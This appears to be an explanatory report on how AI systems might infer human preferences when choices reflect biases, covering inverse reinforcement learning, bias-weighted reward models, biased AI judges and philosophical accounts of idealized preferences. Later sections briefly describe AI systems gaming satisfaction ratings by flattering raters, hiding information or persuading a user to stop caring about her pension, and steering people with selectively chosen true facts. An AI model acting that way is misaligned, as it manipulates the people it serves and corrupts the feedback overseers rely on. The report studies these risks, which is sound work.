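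Better predictions do not show that reflection improved anyone's preferences. The dialogue also gave the model more text about each person, which could have raised its accuracy even if nobody changed their mind. And because everyone judged the test cases after the dialogue, we cannot tell what they would have said without it.

In interviews, several people said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. They may have noticed something they already cared about, or they may have adopted an idea because the system raised it. Slovic and Tversky's method has the same ambiguity, but its participants at least knew they were reading an argument. A suggestion in a friendly conversation may be harder to recognize as an attempt to persuade. Researchers could test for this influence by giving different people different suggestions and seeing whether their answers diverge.

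Reflection also left people disagreeing. Blair and colleagues explained the apple game carefully beforehand, so that differences in judgement would come from people's opinions and not from misunderstandings. Agreement was only 0.34 for the apple game and 0.46 for the car dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One person cared only about whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven things.

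Blair and colleagues trained a simple model on everyone's judgements of the apple game, and it did no better than guessing. The same approach reached 77 percent accuracy for the car dilemmas, where people agreed more. An AI could therefore learn something about Ana from other informed people when most of them agree, but their average answer would be a poor guide to hers when they disagree, as they probably would about how much to give to strangers.

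## Can an AI tell a bias from a preference?

Researchers can ask people to reconsider an inconsistent choice, but an AI often has only a record of what someone did. The person's behaviour depends on what they want and on how they turn those wants into choices, and the AI has to infer both from the same record.

Computer scientists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. They represent what a person wants as a reward function, which scores each outcome. They represent how the person chooses, including any biases, as a planner. A bias model is an assumption about how the planner departs from picking the highest-scoring option.

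### One record, many explanations

Suppose Ana always takes an apple if there is one, and otherwise prefers an orange to a pear. At least three explanations fit:

| Score for apple, orange and pear | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | She takes the fruit she likes most |
| 1, 2, 3 | She takes the fruit she likes least |
| 0, 0, 0 | She doesn't care, and follows a habit |

All three explanations predict the same choice from any bowl of these fruits, so an AI could watch Ana for years without ruling any of them out. But to please her, the AI would buy apples if the first explanation is right and pears if the second is, and it could buy whatever is cheapest if the third is.

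Nobody would take the second explanation seriously for fruit. But an AI that corrects Ana's present bias accepts a limited version of it, because the AI assumes that every payday she picks the option she values less. It needs some reason to accept this explanation for her savings but not for fruit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Whatever Ana wants, a planner that ignores her wants could produce exactly the behaviour we saw. More observation would not help, since the proof assumes that the AI knows what she would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the AI does, it will fall short of the best outcome by at least half the maximum possible amount under some reward function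 it cannot rule out.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function.

Any such program also yields a description of Ana's behaviour, because a few extra lines can apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of what she does. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because each needs only that description and a few more lines:

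- She wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and always makes the worst choice.

A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice. It has to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a longer program is needed but do not prove it. They do show that reversing both parts of a sensible explanation, so that Ana wants the opposite and chooses as badly as she can, adds almost nothing to its length. So favoring simpler explanations can't separate her real wants from their exact opposites.

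The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know that explanation already.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as choosing reasonably. People constantly make these assumptions about each other and often agree on them, but observing behaviour is not enough to derive them.

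Knowing how someone reached a decision can help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and bets against Bob. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the better cards. These goals are opposites, but they lead her to make the same bet. We could tell the two cases apart from the steps in her reasoning, provided we knew what each step meant.

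An AI could also ask Ana for her reasons. But her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and it helps only if the AI assumes that she is usually sincere and usually knows why she acts. These assumptions are sensible, but the experiments on reconsidered choices show that people's answers can depend on what they have just read.

### Writing known biases into the model

One approach is to describe a known bias mathematically and let the AI work out whether it affects a particular person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and present bias.

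They imagined someone walking through a small neighbourhood to find lunch. The walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. An identical donut shop was closer to the starting point, so this was a poor route for someone who wanted donuts all along. The route makes sense if the walker wanted the café and did not foresee the temptation. A walker who did foresee it might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

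The program models many possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, present bias, foresight and tendency to act at random. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, and gives more weight to those more likely to take it.

In one test, the walker ate donuts on two trips and reached the café on a third, by the longer route. A program with no model of present bias inferred that the walker preferred donuts and treated the café trip as random. The program by Evans and colleagues gave a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent also thought the walker preferred the café.

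The program's inferences are therefore somewhat like people's, but the people were almost evenly split. The walker was also fictional, so there were no real wishes to show who was right. In another experiment, people who saw a single trip and knew nothing about the walker's tastes explained it more often by a false belief or a simple preference than by temptation. For example, some thought the walker had not known about the nearer donut shop.

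The program also contains a judgement about which part of the walker's behaviour is bias. It defines a preference as the value of an outcome before any discounting, so it treats all discounting as bias. This hardly matters for lunch, but for Ana's pension it would mean setting both β and δ to 1, though her own plans support only the first change.

An AI needs the right evidence even to separate β from δ. Present bias leads Ana to spend $100 on payday instead of saving it. But she would also spend it if she had no present bias and a yearly δ of 0.94 instead of 0.95, because the benefit of saving would then be worth only about 68 to her, less than the 100 she would give up. Her payday choices fit both explanations, but her plan to save next month, if sincere, fits only present bias.

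Often no extra evidence exists to separate a bias from a preference. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when people discount hyperbolically or in other non-exponential ways, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough about their reward function to identify the best course of action for them.

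### Learning biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one alternative is to let the AI learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around a grid to reach rewards. The twelve kinds of simulated people included perfectly rational, short-sighted, overconfident and present-biased ones, and half of the twelve kinds also acted partly at random.

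Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how each simulated person planned, and then searched for the rewards that best explained the person's movements. To get around the ambiguity result, they assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the AI knows what the person wants on some of the tasks, or that the person is close to rational. In the second case, the network starts by imitating a rational planner and then adjusts.

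They scored each method by how much reward an AI could collect by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is perfectly rational | 67.0 |
| Assume the person is rational apart from random mistakes | 79.7 |
| Learn the biases, knowing what the person wants on some tasks | 89.5 |
| Learn the biases, starting from a rational planner | 86.4 |
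| Learn the biases with no such starting point | 2.6 |

Learning the biases worked better than making a wrong assumption, but it failed almost completely without a starting point. We would expect that failure from the ambiguity result.

The neural network was also an imprecise planner. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact planning method scored 98.1, while the learned planners scored about 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, at least with the planners available in 2019. Better networks could reduce the loss, but they would still need the assumptions.

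Those assumptions are harder to defend for real people. People may plan differently on tasks that look similar, as Augenblick and colleagues found for work and money. An AI would also need tasks where it already knows what Ana wants. Chess might qualify, since she presumably wants to win, but charitable giving does not.

### Assuming that people use limited thought well

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, see problems with both approaches. A list of biases may leave out important ones, and an AI that infers people's biases without constraints could infer absurd ones. They suggest resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. It could explain many biases at once and limit which errors an AI considers plausible.

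The assumption excludes someone who always picks the fruit they like least, because that person would do all the work of ranking the fruit and then waste it. The assumption also predicts where mistakes should occur. If ten more minutes of thought would improve Ana's $12 donation by only a few cents' worth, she is right to rely on a quick feeling. Enke and colleagues found that people's discounting looks stranger when the arithmetic is harder, which fits this prediction.

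Resource rationality is less helpful when the stakes are high. Ana could gain thousands of dollars from ten minutes of arithmetic about her pension, so the assumption predicts that she will do it. If she doesn't, she may find the task unusually unpleasant, not realize how much is at stake, or care little about her life at seventy-five. The AI would still have to find out which explanation is right.

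One version of the idea treats biases as sensible shortcuts for the conditions in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann also object that this version is extremely difficult to apply and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### When the bias model is wrong

Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take. An AI that assumed present bias might conclude instead that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

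Their simulations show that the harm from a wrong model varies greatly. The exact planning method assumed everyone was rational, yet it scored 96.1 for present-biased people who did not foresee their own temptation. Shah and colleagues suggest that methods like this can succeed because people often reach the best reward eventually, which shows the AI where it is. The same method scored only 8.7 for otherwise rational people who sometimes moved at random, because it interpreted every mistake as purposeful.

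Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulated several biases and found that small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the inferred rewards, as long as certain conditions were likely to hold. But mistaking a preference for a bias is a larger error. If Ana spends her salary because her sister needs help with the rent, an AI that attributes this to present bias has misunderstood what she wants.

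A bias can even make preferences easier to infer if the AI models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of someone choosing whether to risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away, whichever reward they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, so the AI can tell which one it is. An AI that ignored biased choices would lose this information.

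### Giving biased judgements less weight

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. People see two answers to a question and pick the one they think is better. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In May 2026, Horter and colleagues tested a way to reduce the effect of cognitive biases on this process.

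The usual method assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is:

logistic(w × (r₁ − r₂)), where logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and w measures how reliably people pick the better one. Most developers use the same w for every comparison. Horter and colleagues had an AI judge estimate the probability D that each human choice reflected a bias, and then set:

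w = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, if the judge puts the chance of bias at 0.8, the weight is logistic(−3), or about 0.05. At 0.2, it is about 0.95. In their main experiment, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, which made the weight fall much more sharply.

The main experiment used 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired the least biased answer with the most biased one. They simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model judged each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. It was wrong more often than right about some biases, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to decide when to reverse its verdicts.

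Before any of this training, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time. After training with the adjusted weights, it did so 67.6 percent of the time. With the same weight for every comparison, or with random weights, the figure was about 2 percent. Horter and colleagues also varied the share of biased choices:

| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers, same weight for all | Correct answers, adjusted weights |
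|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A constant weight fails because it leaves the majority unchanged. If three of every four choices favour the biased answer, the reward model gives that answer a higher score, and the language model learns to choose it nearly every time. With adjusted weights, three biased choices at 0.05 each total 0.15, against 0.95 for the one correct choice.

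The judge had to assess each choice, not just the situation. In a smaller experiment with another set of questions, Horter and colleagues lowered the weight of every choice made in a situation likely to cause bias. The model then gave the correct answer only 9.4 percent of the time, compared with 54.6 percent when the judge looked at the chosen answer. When someone resists a bias that most people give in to, their choice is especially useful evidence, but the cruder method gives that choice less weight too.

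### Who decided which answers were biased?

Horter and colleagues show that training can succeed even when most human choices are mistaken, if we already know what counts as a mistake and a judge can usually recognize it. They do not show that an AI can discover which choices are mistakes, because they fixed the correct answers beforehand and simulated the biased choices. They also relied on those answers to label the examples used to correct the judge and to choose k and θ.

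The results depended largely on the judge's accuracy. Overall, it picked out the more biased answer 82.2 percent of the time. For the 21 biases where it was more than 85 percent accurate, training with adjusted weights beat ordinary training by more than 80 percentage points. For the four biases where it was less than 55 percent accurate, the gain was at most one point.

Lowering a choice's weight also doesn't reverse the choice. As the weight approaches zero, the formula gives each answer a probability of one half, so the choice provides no evidence either way. The method worked because some of the simulated choices were correct. If Ana spends her salary every payday and the AI gives all those choices a weight near zero, it would need other evidence, such as her plans, to learn that she wants to save. Similarly, if the AI ignored her $12 offer for a hundred lives, it would still need evidence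 about whether to raise that offer to $1,000 or keep it and lower her offer for one life.

The tests covered only one of this report's three patterns. The main questions came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which covers 30 biases that researchers often discuss in connection with management. These include hyperbolic discounting, but not scope neglect or errors in affective forecasting. Every question concerns a manager's decision, so even the discounting questions differ from Ana's pension case. The smaller set of questions covered eight biases and none of the three patterns. One of the eight was insensitivity to sample size, which sounds like scope neglect but means trusting a small sample as much as a large one.

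### Biased judges

An AI judge may have biases of its own. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. Hyperbolic discounting was among the more noticeable, averaging 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum).

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with people across four studies. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, which people did not. Such a model might advise Ana against moving if she asked whether to go, and against staying if she asked whether to stay. Cheung and colleagues traced these biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. This training often relies on human feedback,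 so an AI judge may have picked up biases from the same kind of data it is supposed to correct.

Later work suggests that the effect of wording depends on the subject. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that negative wording changed models' answers nearly twice as much in financial dilemmas as in medical ones, but it used only two scenarios per subject.

Models can also show something very like scope neglect. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. They described the ratings with an exponent that works like scope elasticity, so an exponent of 1 means the ratings grow in proportion to the sums. When nine models rated each sum separately, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. With an exponent of 0.2, a sum ten times as large gets a rating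 only 1.6 times as strong. When two of the models rated all the sums together, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98.

People also respond more to amounts when they see them side by side. A judge may therefore assess Ana's $12 differently if it is shown her $10 offer at the same time. However, the models were rating small sums of money themselves, not predicting a user's feelings or valuing lives. Other models err in the opposite direction. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* found that when a dilemma spelled out serious consequences, some larger models completely reversed their answers, while people shifted only moderately (the 2026 study's example is banning a user from a social media platform). Such a judge might treat Ana's moderate response to numbers as an error because its own response is extreme.

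Models are no more reliable about time. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most tested models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew and the delay shrank. Asking a model to explain its reasoning may not help. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a small model whose written reasoning reinforced its present bias, for instance by citing the risk of inflation over a seven-day delay.

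Some of these models are small or have since been replaced, and stronger judges can be much better at recognizing textbook biases. Horter and colleagues used a more capable model on the smaller set of questions, and it identified the biased answer 98 percent of the time. But those questions had agreed answers, and skill at spotting a well-known fallacy is poor evidence that a model can tell whether Ana's giving reflects a mistake or a moral view.

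Horter and colleagues added random errors to the judge's answers until it was only 57 percent accurate, and the adjusted weights still did more good than harm. But random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, whereas a judge that shares people's biases would make the same error repeatedly. The question can also bias the judge's answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges tend to confirm whatever hypothesis their instructions suggest, so asking one whether Ana's offer shows scope neglect may make a yes more likely.

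Developers can test for some of these problems by changing details that should not matter. They could show a judge Ana's two offers separately and then together, ask whether her choice is biased and then whether it is reasonable, and describe the case with and without naming the suspected bias. If the verdict changes, the AI should not use it to correct her. A stable verdict would be more useful, but it could still be wrong, because a judge can apply the wrong standard consistently.

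## Do corrected preferences still belong to the person?

Suppose an AI works out that Ana, under suitable conditions, would give $1,000 rather than $12 to save a hundred lives. Ana doesn't recognize the figure as hers. The AI may be right about what she would want in those conditions, but that alone gives her no reason to spend the money. She would also want different things after a blow to the head or a year in a cult, and few people would say those wants should govern her life now, so the AI needs a reason to treat the corrected preference differently.

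*Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* explains that any theory that bases a person's good on their own attitudes has to sort flawed attitudes from sound ones while leaving ultimate authority with the person. If an AI rejects Ana's $12 for breaking a standard she has never accepted, that authority has passed to whoever chose the standard.

### Four tests of ownership

One test is whether the correction follows from what Ana already cares about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle 1999) describes the intuition behind this test, that the ends we use to judge a person's life must not be completely alien to the person's own ends. The test works well for correcting false beliefs, but it gives no clear answer when a person's concerns conflict. Ana's $10 for one life supports raising her $12 for 100 lives to $1,000, but her $12 also supports cutting the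 $10 to 12 cents. The test can also be too strict, because people can come to love things that don't follow from their present concerns.

Another test is endorsement, meaning that Ana accepts a correction once someone has explained it and the reasons for it. This test allows her to acquire new concerns. But people may accept a correction out of deference, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did when they changed their choices to fit absurd rules.

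The endorsement test also leaves out how the person came to agree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn them into an egoist. They might refuse to read it, even though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and they would be glad of their new outlook afterward. So a third test is whether Ana approves of the steps that lead from her current preferences to the corrected ones. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a related limit in Railton's theory, because what my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably convey to me. But Ana might approve of every step and still end up with preferences she would have rejected at the start, so the AI should tell her where the steps lead.

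The last test comes from Railton, who thought a person's good must be able to engage them, at least if they were rational and informed. He called a conception of someone's good that failed to do this "intolerably alienating". Sobel points out that the person need not already want the thing. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it is not alienated from it. It would be strange for visitors to a town to avoid asking locals where to eat for fear of acquiring alien desires. People can also disown a desire that feels familiar, as Ana might reject her guilt about spending once she sees that she got it from her parents.

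Here is how the four tests might apply to Ana:

| Test | Giving $1,000 to save a hundred lives | Turning down the job after a corrected forecast | Saving $100 this payday |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows from what she cares about | Only if she thinks every life counts equally and stands by her $10 | Yes, because her weights stay the same | Yes, if her plan to save is sincere |
| She accepts it once informed | Doubtful, since she may choose a smaller sum | Likely, if she trusts the evidence | Likely beforehand, less likely on payday |
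| She approves of the steps | Yes to arithmetic, perhaps not to weeks of harrowing photographs | Yes to hearing from people who moved | Yes to seeing her broken resolutions, perhaps not to frightening stories |
| She doesn't find it alien | It may feel like someone else's generosity | It may, if the AI ignores her wish for a challenge | Probably not, since she keeps making the same plan |

Her preferences are most clearly still her own when only her forecast is corrected, because that changes a belief without changing what she cares about. They would be less clearly her own if the correction also removed her pure time preference, because none of her plans suggest that she wants to be rid of it.

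### Could one informed self judge every life?

These tests often rely on what an informed Ana would think. Full-information theories require Ana to imagine her possible lives as well as understand them intellectually, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of work by the philosopher Connie Rosati. Rosati and Sobel both argued that no single person could do this for every life open to them.

Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Someone who has had many kisses can't experience another as if it were their first. Similarly, a version of Ana who has spent twenty years abroad can't know what staying at home is like for someone who never left.

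In a 1994 paper, Sobel considered whether amnesia could solve the problem. The informed self would live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But a quiet life that felt contented at the time might seem dull when remembered after several adventurous ones. The process might also drive the person mad. And an advisor used to perfect understanding might think ordinary Ana better off dead even if she was enjoying her life, much as we might judge our own lives after severe brain damage.

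One reply is to replace the single advisor with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Several informed versions of Ana, each familiar with a different life, would vote and bargain, so none of them would need to have lived every life. But each would still judge the others' lives from outside, and someone would have to choose the members and the voting rules.

A simpler reply is that an AI doesn't need to rank every life Ana could lead. She is choosing between two cities, and she would care about mostly the same things in either. Fumagalli's informed preferences, which don't require complete knowledge, may be enough. This reply is weaker when the options would change what she cares about, as having a child might.

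Rosati also questioned the authority of an informed self. Suppose learning everything about charities made Ana cynical, and the cynical Ana advised her to give nothing. Ana might reply that she doesn't want to be that kind of person. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) answers Rosati by treating such personal ideals as part of what motivates a person. The AI would then have to consider Ana's wish to remain generous along with her other desires. That helps if her ideals are clear, but she may admire both generosity and hard-headedness, which can conflict.

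The philosopher David Velleman (1988) raised a different problem for Brandt, who wanted people to confront the facts vividly. A person can learn the same facts from figures, photographs or a story, and each may move them differently. Ana may offer more for one life after reading one family's story, and more for a hundred after seeing a hundred photographs. Neither presentation is false, so we can't use accuracy to decide which response counts as her informed preference.

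Brandt's defenders could require a preference to stay roughly the same across many accurate presentations of the facts. If Ana settled on about $40 for a hundred lives whether she saw figures, photographs or letters, the AI would have good evidence of what she wants when informed. If her answers ranged from $15 to $900, it should tell her so rather than pick one and call it her true preference.

### Why should a subjectivist idealize?

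Subjectivists about well-being hold that things are good for a person because that person wants them. In a 2005 paper, David Enoch asked why subjectivists then appeal to what people would want under better conditions instead of what people want now.

Enoch compared this with reading a watch. We replace a weak battery because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to replace the battery. Similarly, if Ana's wants made things good for her, they would not need to track anything, so it is unclear why we should improve them. He concluded that subjectivists face a dilemma. Using actual desires fits their theory but gives implausible answers, such as that drinking petrol is good for someone who thinks it is gin. They get better answers if they use idealized desires, but then they seem to assume that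 some things are good for people whatever they want.

Sobel replies that idealization tracks the facts about what each option would be like. A careful test of which ice cream someone likes best might have them cleanse their palate between flavours, arrive equally hungry each time and taste the flavours in different orders. Its designers don't need to know which flavour will win, or to think that any flavour is the right one to prefer. They only want the person to respond to the flavour itself and not to the lingering taste of toothpaste. Sobel argues that without accurate information, a person's desire is in a sense for the option as they falsely imagine it.

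This answers Enoch for some corrections. If Ana wants to move because she imagines years of delight, she is attracted to a city that doesn't exist, and a better forecast lets her respond to the real one. The same reasoning supports explaining what a hundred deaths involve if she pictured only one. But Sobel accepts that this justifies an idealization only if it gives a more accurate understanding of the options. If Ana understands exactly what both rescues would achieve and still offers $10 and $12, or pictures her old age perfectly and still cares less about it, Sobel's argument gives an AI no reason to change these preferences.

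Some subjectivists would permit even less, using information only to find the best means to what the person already wants for its own sake. Sobel also lets information change what the person wants for its own sake. The two views may give the same result for Ana's job, because she already cares about happiness. They could differ if learning about distant strangers gave her a new concern for them.

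### Many possible selves

Carlsmith thinks even the best-informed version of a person may have no special authority. He imagines meeting a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This self shows him its ideal world, where light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines that probably aren't conscious. The closest comparisons it can offer are happiness and abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and the enhanced self says choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

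He has to decide whether to trust the process that produced the enhanced self. He can't check that self's advice against his real values, because the process was supposed to determine what those values are. He considers three ways to choose a process.

One way to idealize someone's preferences is to give them all the facts. But they may end up with different values depending on what they read or experience first, and facts alone don't resolve conflicts between things they care about. Another way is to let their present attitudes choose the process. For example, Ana might prefer quiet reflection to argument. But she could be torn about this too, and might reject her chosen method if it led her to abandon her sister. A third way is to let the idealized self approve the process that created it. This approval proves little, because a thoroughly brainwashed person may also approve of having been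 brainwashed.

Many different processes might still lead to similar conclusions. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats or devote his life to eating bricks, so he has good reason to avoid both. If every reasonable way of informing Ana led her to choose the charity that saves more people for the same money, the AI could recommend it without deciding which version of her was authoritative.

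When idealized versions of a person disagree, Carlsmith thinks the person must partly create their values by choosing. One informed Ana might build her life around ambition and another around her family. On his view, she can take advice from both, but neither can tell her who she already is. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self.

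If no standard guides such a choice, it may be arbitrary, and Carlsmith admits he has not solved this difficulty. But the difficulty doesn't affect ordinary mistakes. Ana can't make her pension secure by deciding that it is, and an AI that corrects her belief about it leaves her free to decide what kind of life she wants.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) argue that many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts through inattention, weak will and poor reasoning. On this view, economists correct biases to recover the inner agent's preferences. Infante and colleagues object that psychology gives us no reason to think such an agent exists.

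In a cafeteria example made famous by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, customers tend to pick whichever food they see first. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. How appealing the cake seems may depend on where it is, and better reasoning need not change that. Even with perfect attention, information and self-control, the customer might still want different desserts in the two cases, and so may have no hidden preference between cake and fruit to recover.

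The criticism clearly applies to an AI that assumes Ana has a fixed price per life underlying her $10 and $12. She may never have had one. If she settles on $300 for a hundred lives after thinking about it, she may have formed a new preference rather than uncovered an old one. Similarly, her preferences on payday and her preferences when planning may both be an ordinary part of her, with no deeper set of preferences that determines the right β.

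Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct preferences for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. To say that Fred made a mistake when he asked for box A, we only need to know that he wanted the diamond and was wrong about where it was, even if his other preferences were inconsistent. In later work, Bernheim similarly calls a choice a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options and would have chosen differently had they understood them.

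These replies support corrections that start from an identifiable error, but not the removal of every inconsistency. Bernheim and Rangel's standard avoids the problem by leaving some options unranked. Ana could also make the correction herself. If she sees that two of her choices conflict and changes one, the result is hers even if no earlier preference determined it.

### The "true self"

People often talk as if they could tell which part of someone is real. A friend might say that the real Ana is the one who saves, and that spending on payday isn't like her. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) studied how people make these judgements.

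In their first study, people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. In the second, liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes brought out a person's true self, and each group tended to see it in behaviour that fit its own values.

The third study tested whether observers simply trust feelings more than beliefs, or the reverse, by describing people whose feelings conflicted with their beliefs. Observers still tended to identify the true self with whichever one they thought was good.

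These judgements are therefore weak evidence about what belongs to Ana. People will probably identify her with her plan to save if they admire thrift, or with her spending if they admire spontaneity. An AI trained on human judgements could learn the same habit. Because most people approve of generosity and prudence, it might conclude that she is generous and prudent deep down, and then present its correction as a discovery about her.

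Even given these experiments, Ana's own sense of who she is can still count, because she knows things about her history and hopes that observers don't. If she says that her resolution to save is more truly hers than her spending, the AI can at least treat this as evidence that she endorses saving. But she may describe herself in flattering terms too, so the AI should also look at what she does when she has time to think and nobody is watching.

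### Approval that the AI helped to produce

Waiting to see whether Ana is glad of a correction may not be enough to check it, even when no AI is involved, because she might approve of either city. Conversely, Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who would disapprove of either choice, since they would prefer to be unmarried if they married, and married if they stayed single.

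An AI makes this worse because it can influence the preferences later used to judge it. Suppose a company rewards an AI according to how satisfied Ana is at the end of the year. The AI could satisfy her by helping her save or, perhaps more easily, by persuading her that old age isn't worth worrying about.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem with a mathematical model in which a person's preferences can change in response to what an AI does. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, and his present preferences score the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. Whether the AI should show them depends on which of his preferences do the scoring:

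| Which preferences count | What the AI should do |
|---|---|
| Those Bob starts with | Never show him the theories |
| Those he has at each moment | Show them if there are at least three rounds, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Those he ends up with | Show them, even if there is only one round |
| All of them, with none worse off than if the AI did nothing | Do nothing |

Relying only on final preferences gives the AI what Carroll and colleagues call "carte blanche" to influence people. They see a similar problem in the usual way of training chatbots, where people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can earn a high rating by being helpful, but also by flattering the rater or hiding information.

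Relying on Bob's initial preferences doesn't work in general. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would have to keep him one, and even win him back if he began to have doubts. The model also doesn't establish which kinds of influence are acceptable. The same numbers could describe a frightened patient who hates the first session of therapy and later values every session, and in that case the influence can look desirable.

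Carroll and colleagues group bias correction with coherent extrapolated volition, because both select one set of preferences as the right one and judge everything by it. Someone still has to justify that selection, even when it corrects a bias, and acting on the selected preferences may change them. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and he then hates the life. If the AI continues to follow his original ambition, it will keep him working as a poet.

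Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and try to set limits on how. One of their conditions is reflective endorsement, which means that the person should not strongly regret what happened when judging by the preferences they have at the end. On its own, this condition would let the AI make Bob a conspiracy theorist, since he would be content with the result. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other conditions, including a limit on the AI's influence. They measure influence by comparing the person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline:

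influence at time t = distance between (average preferences with the AI) and (average preferences under the baseline)

The AI must keep this distance below one limit at every point, and the total distance over time below another. Suppose we measure Ana's attachment to her sister by how many points of happiness she would give up to live near her.

| Year after moving | Without the AI | With the AI | Distance |
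|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The distances add up to 1.0, so the AI would have broken a limit of 0.5 on the total, even if Ana said in the third year that she was delighted with her new life.

Because the limit compares averages, it could miss an AI that was equally likely to make Ana much more attached to her sister or much less. It also depends on the baseline, which might be an AI that does very little or, in education, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline without intervention works badly when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. In that case, a large change may restore the person's control over their life.

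They also require that the AI not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The AI could tell Ana the true risk that her pension fund will fail, but could not exaggerate the poverty she faces to make her save. This rules out lying, but the AI could still steer her with true statements, for example by showing her only the happiest people who moved to the city. Kanwal and Tran present their conditions as one possible set, and accept that choosing which changes count as improvements requires value judgements.

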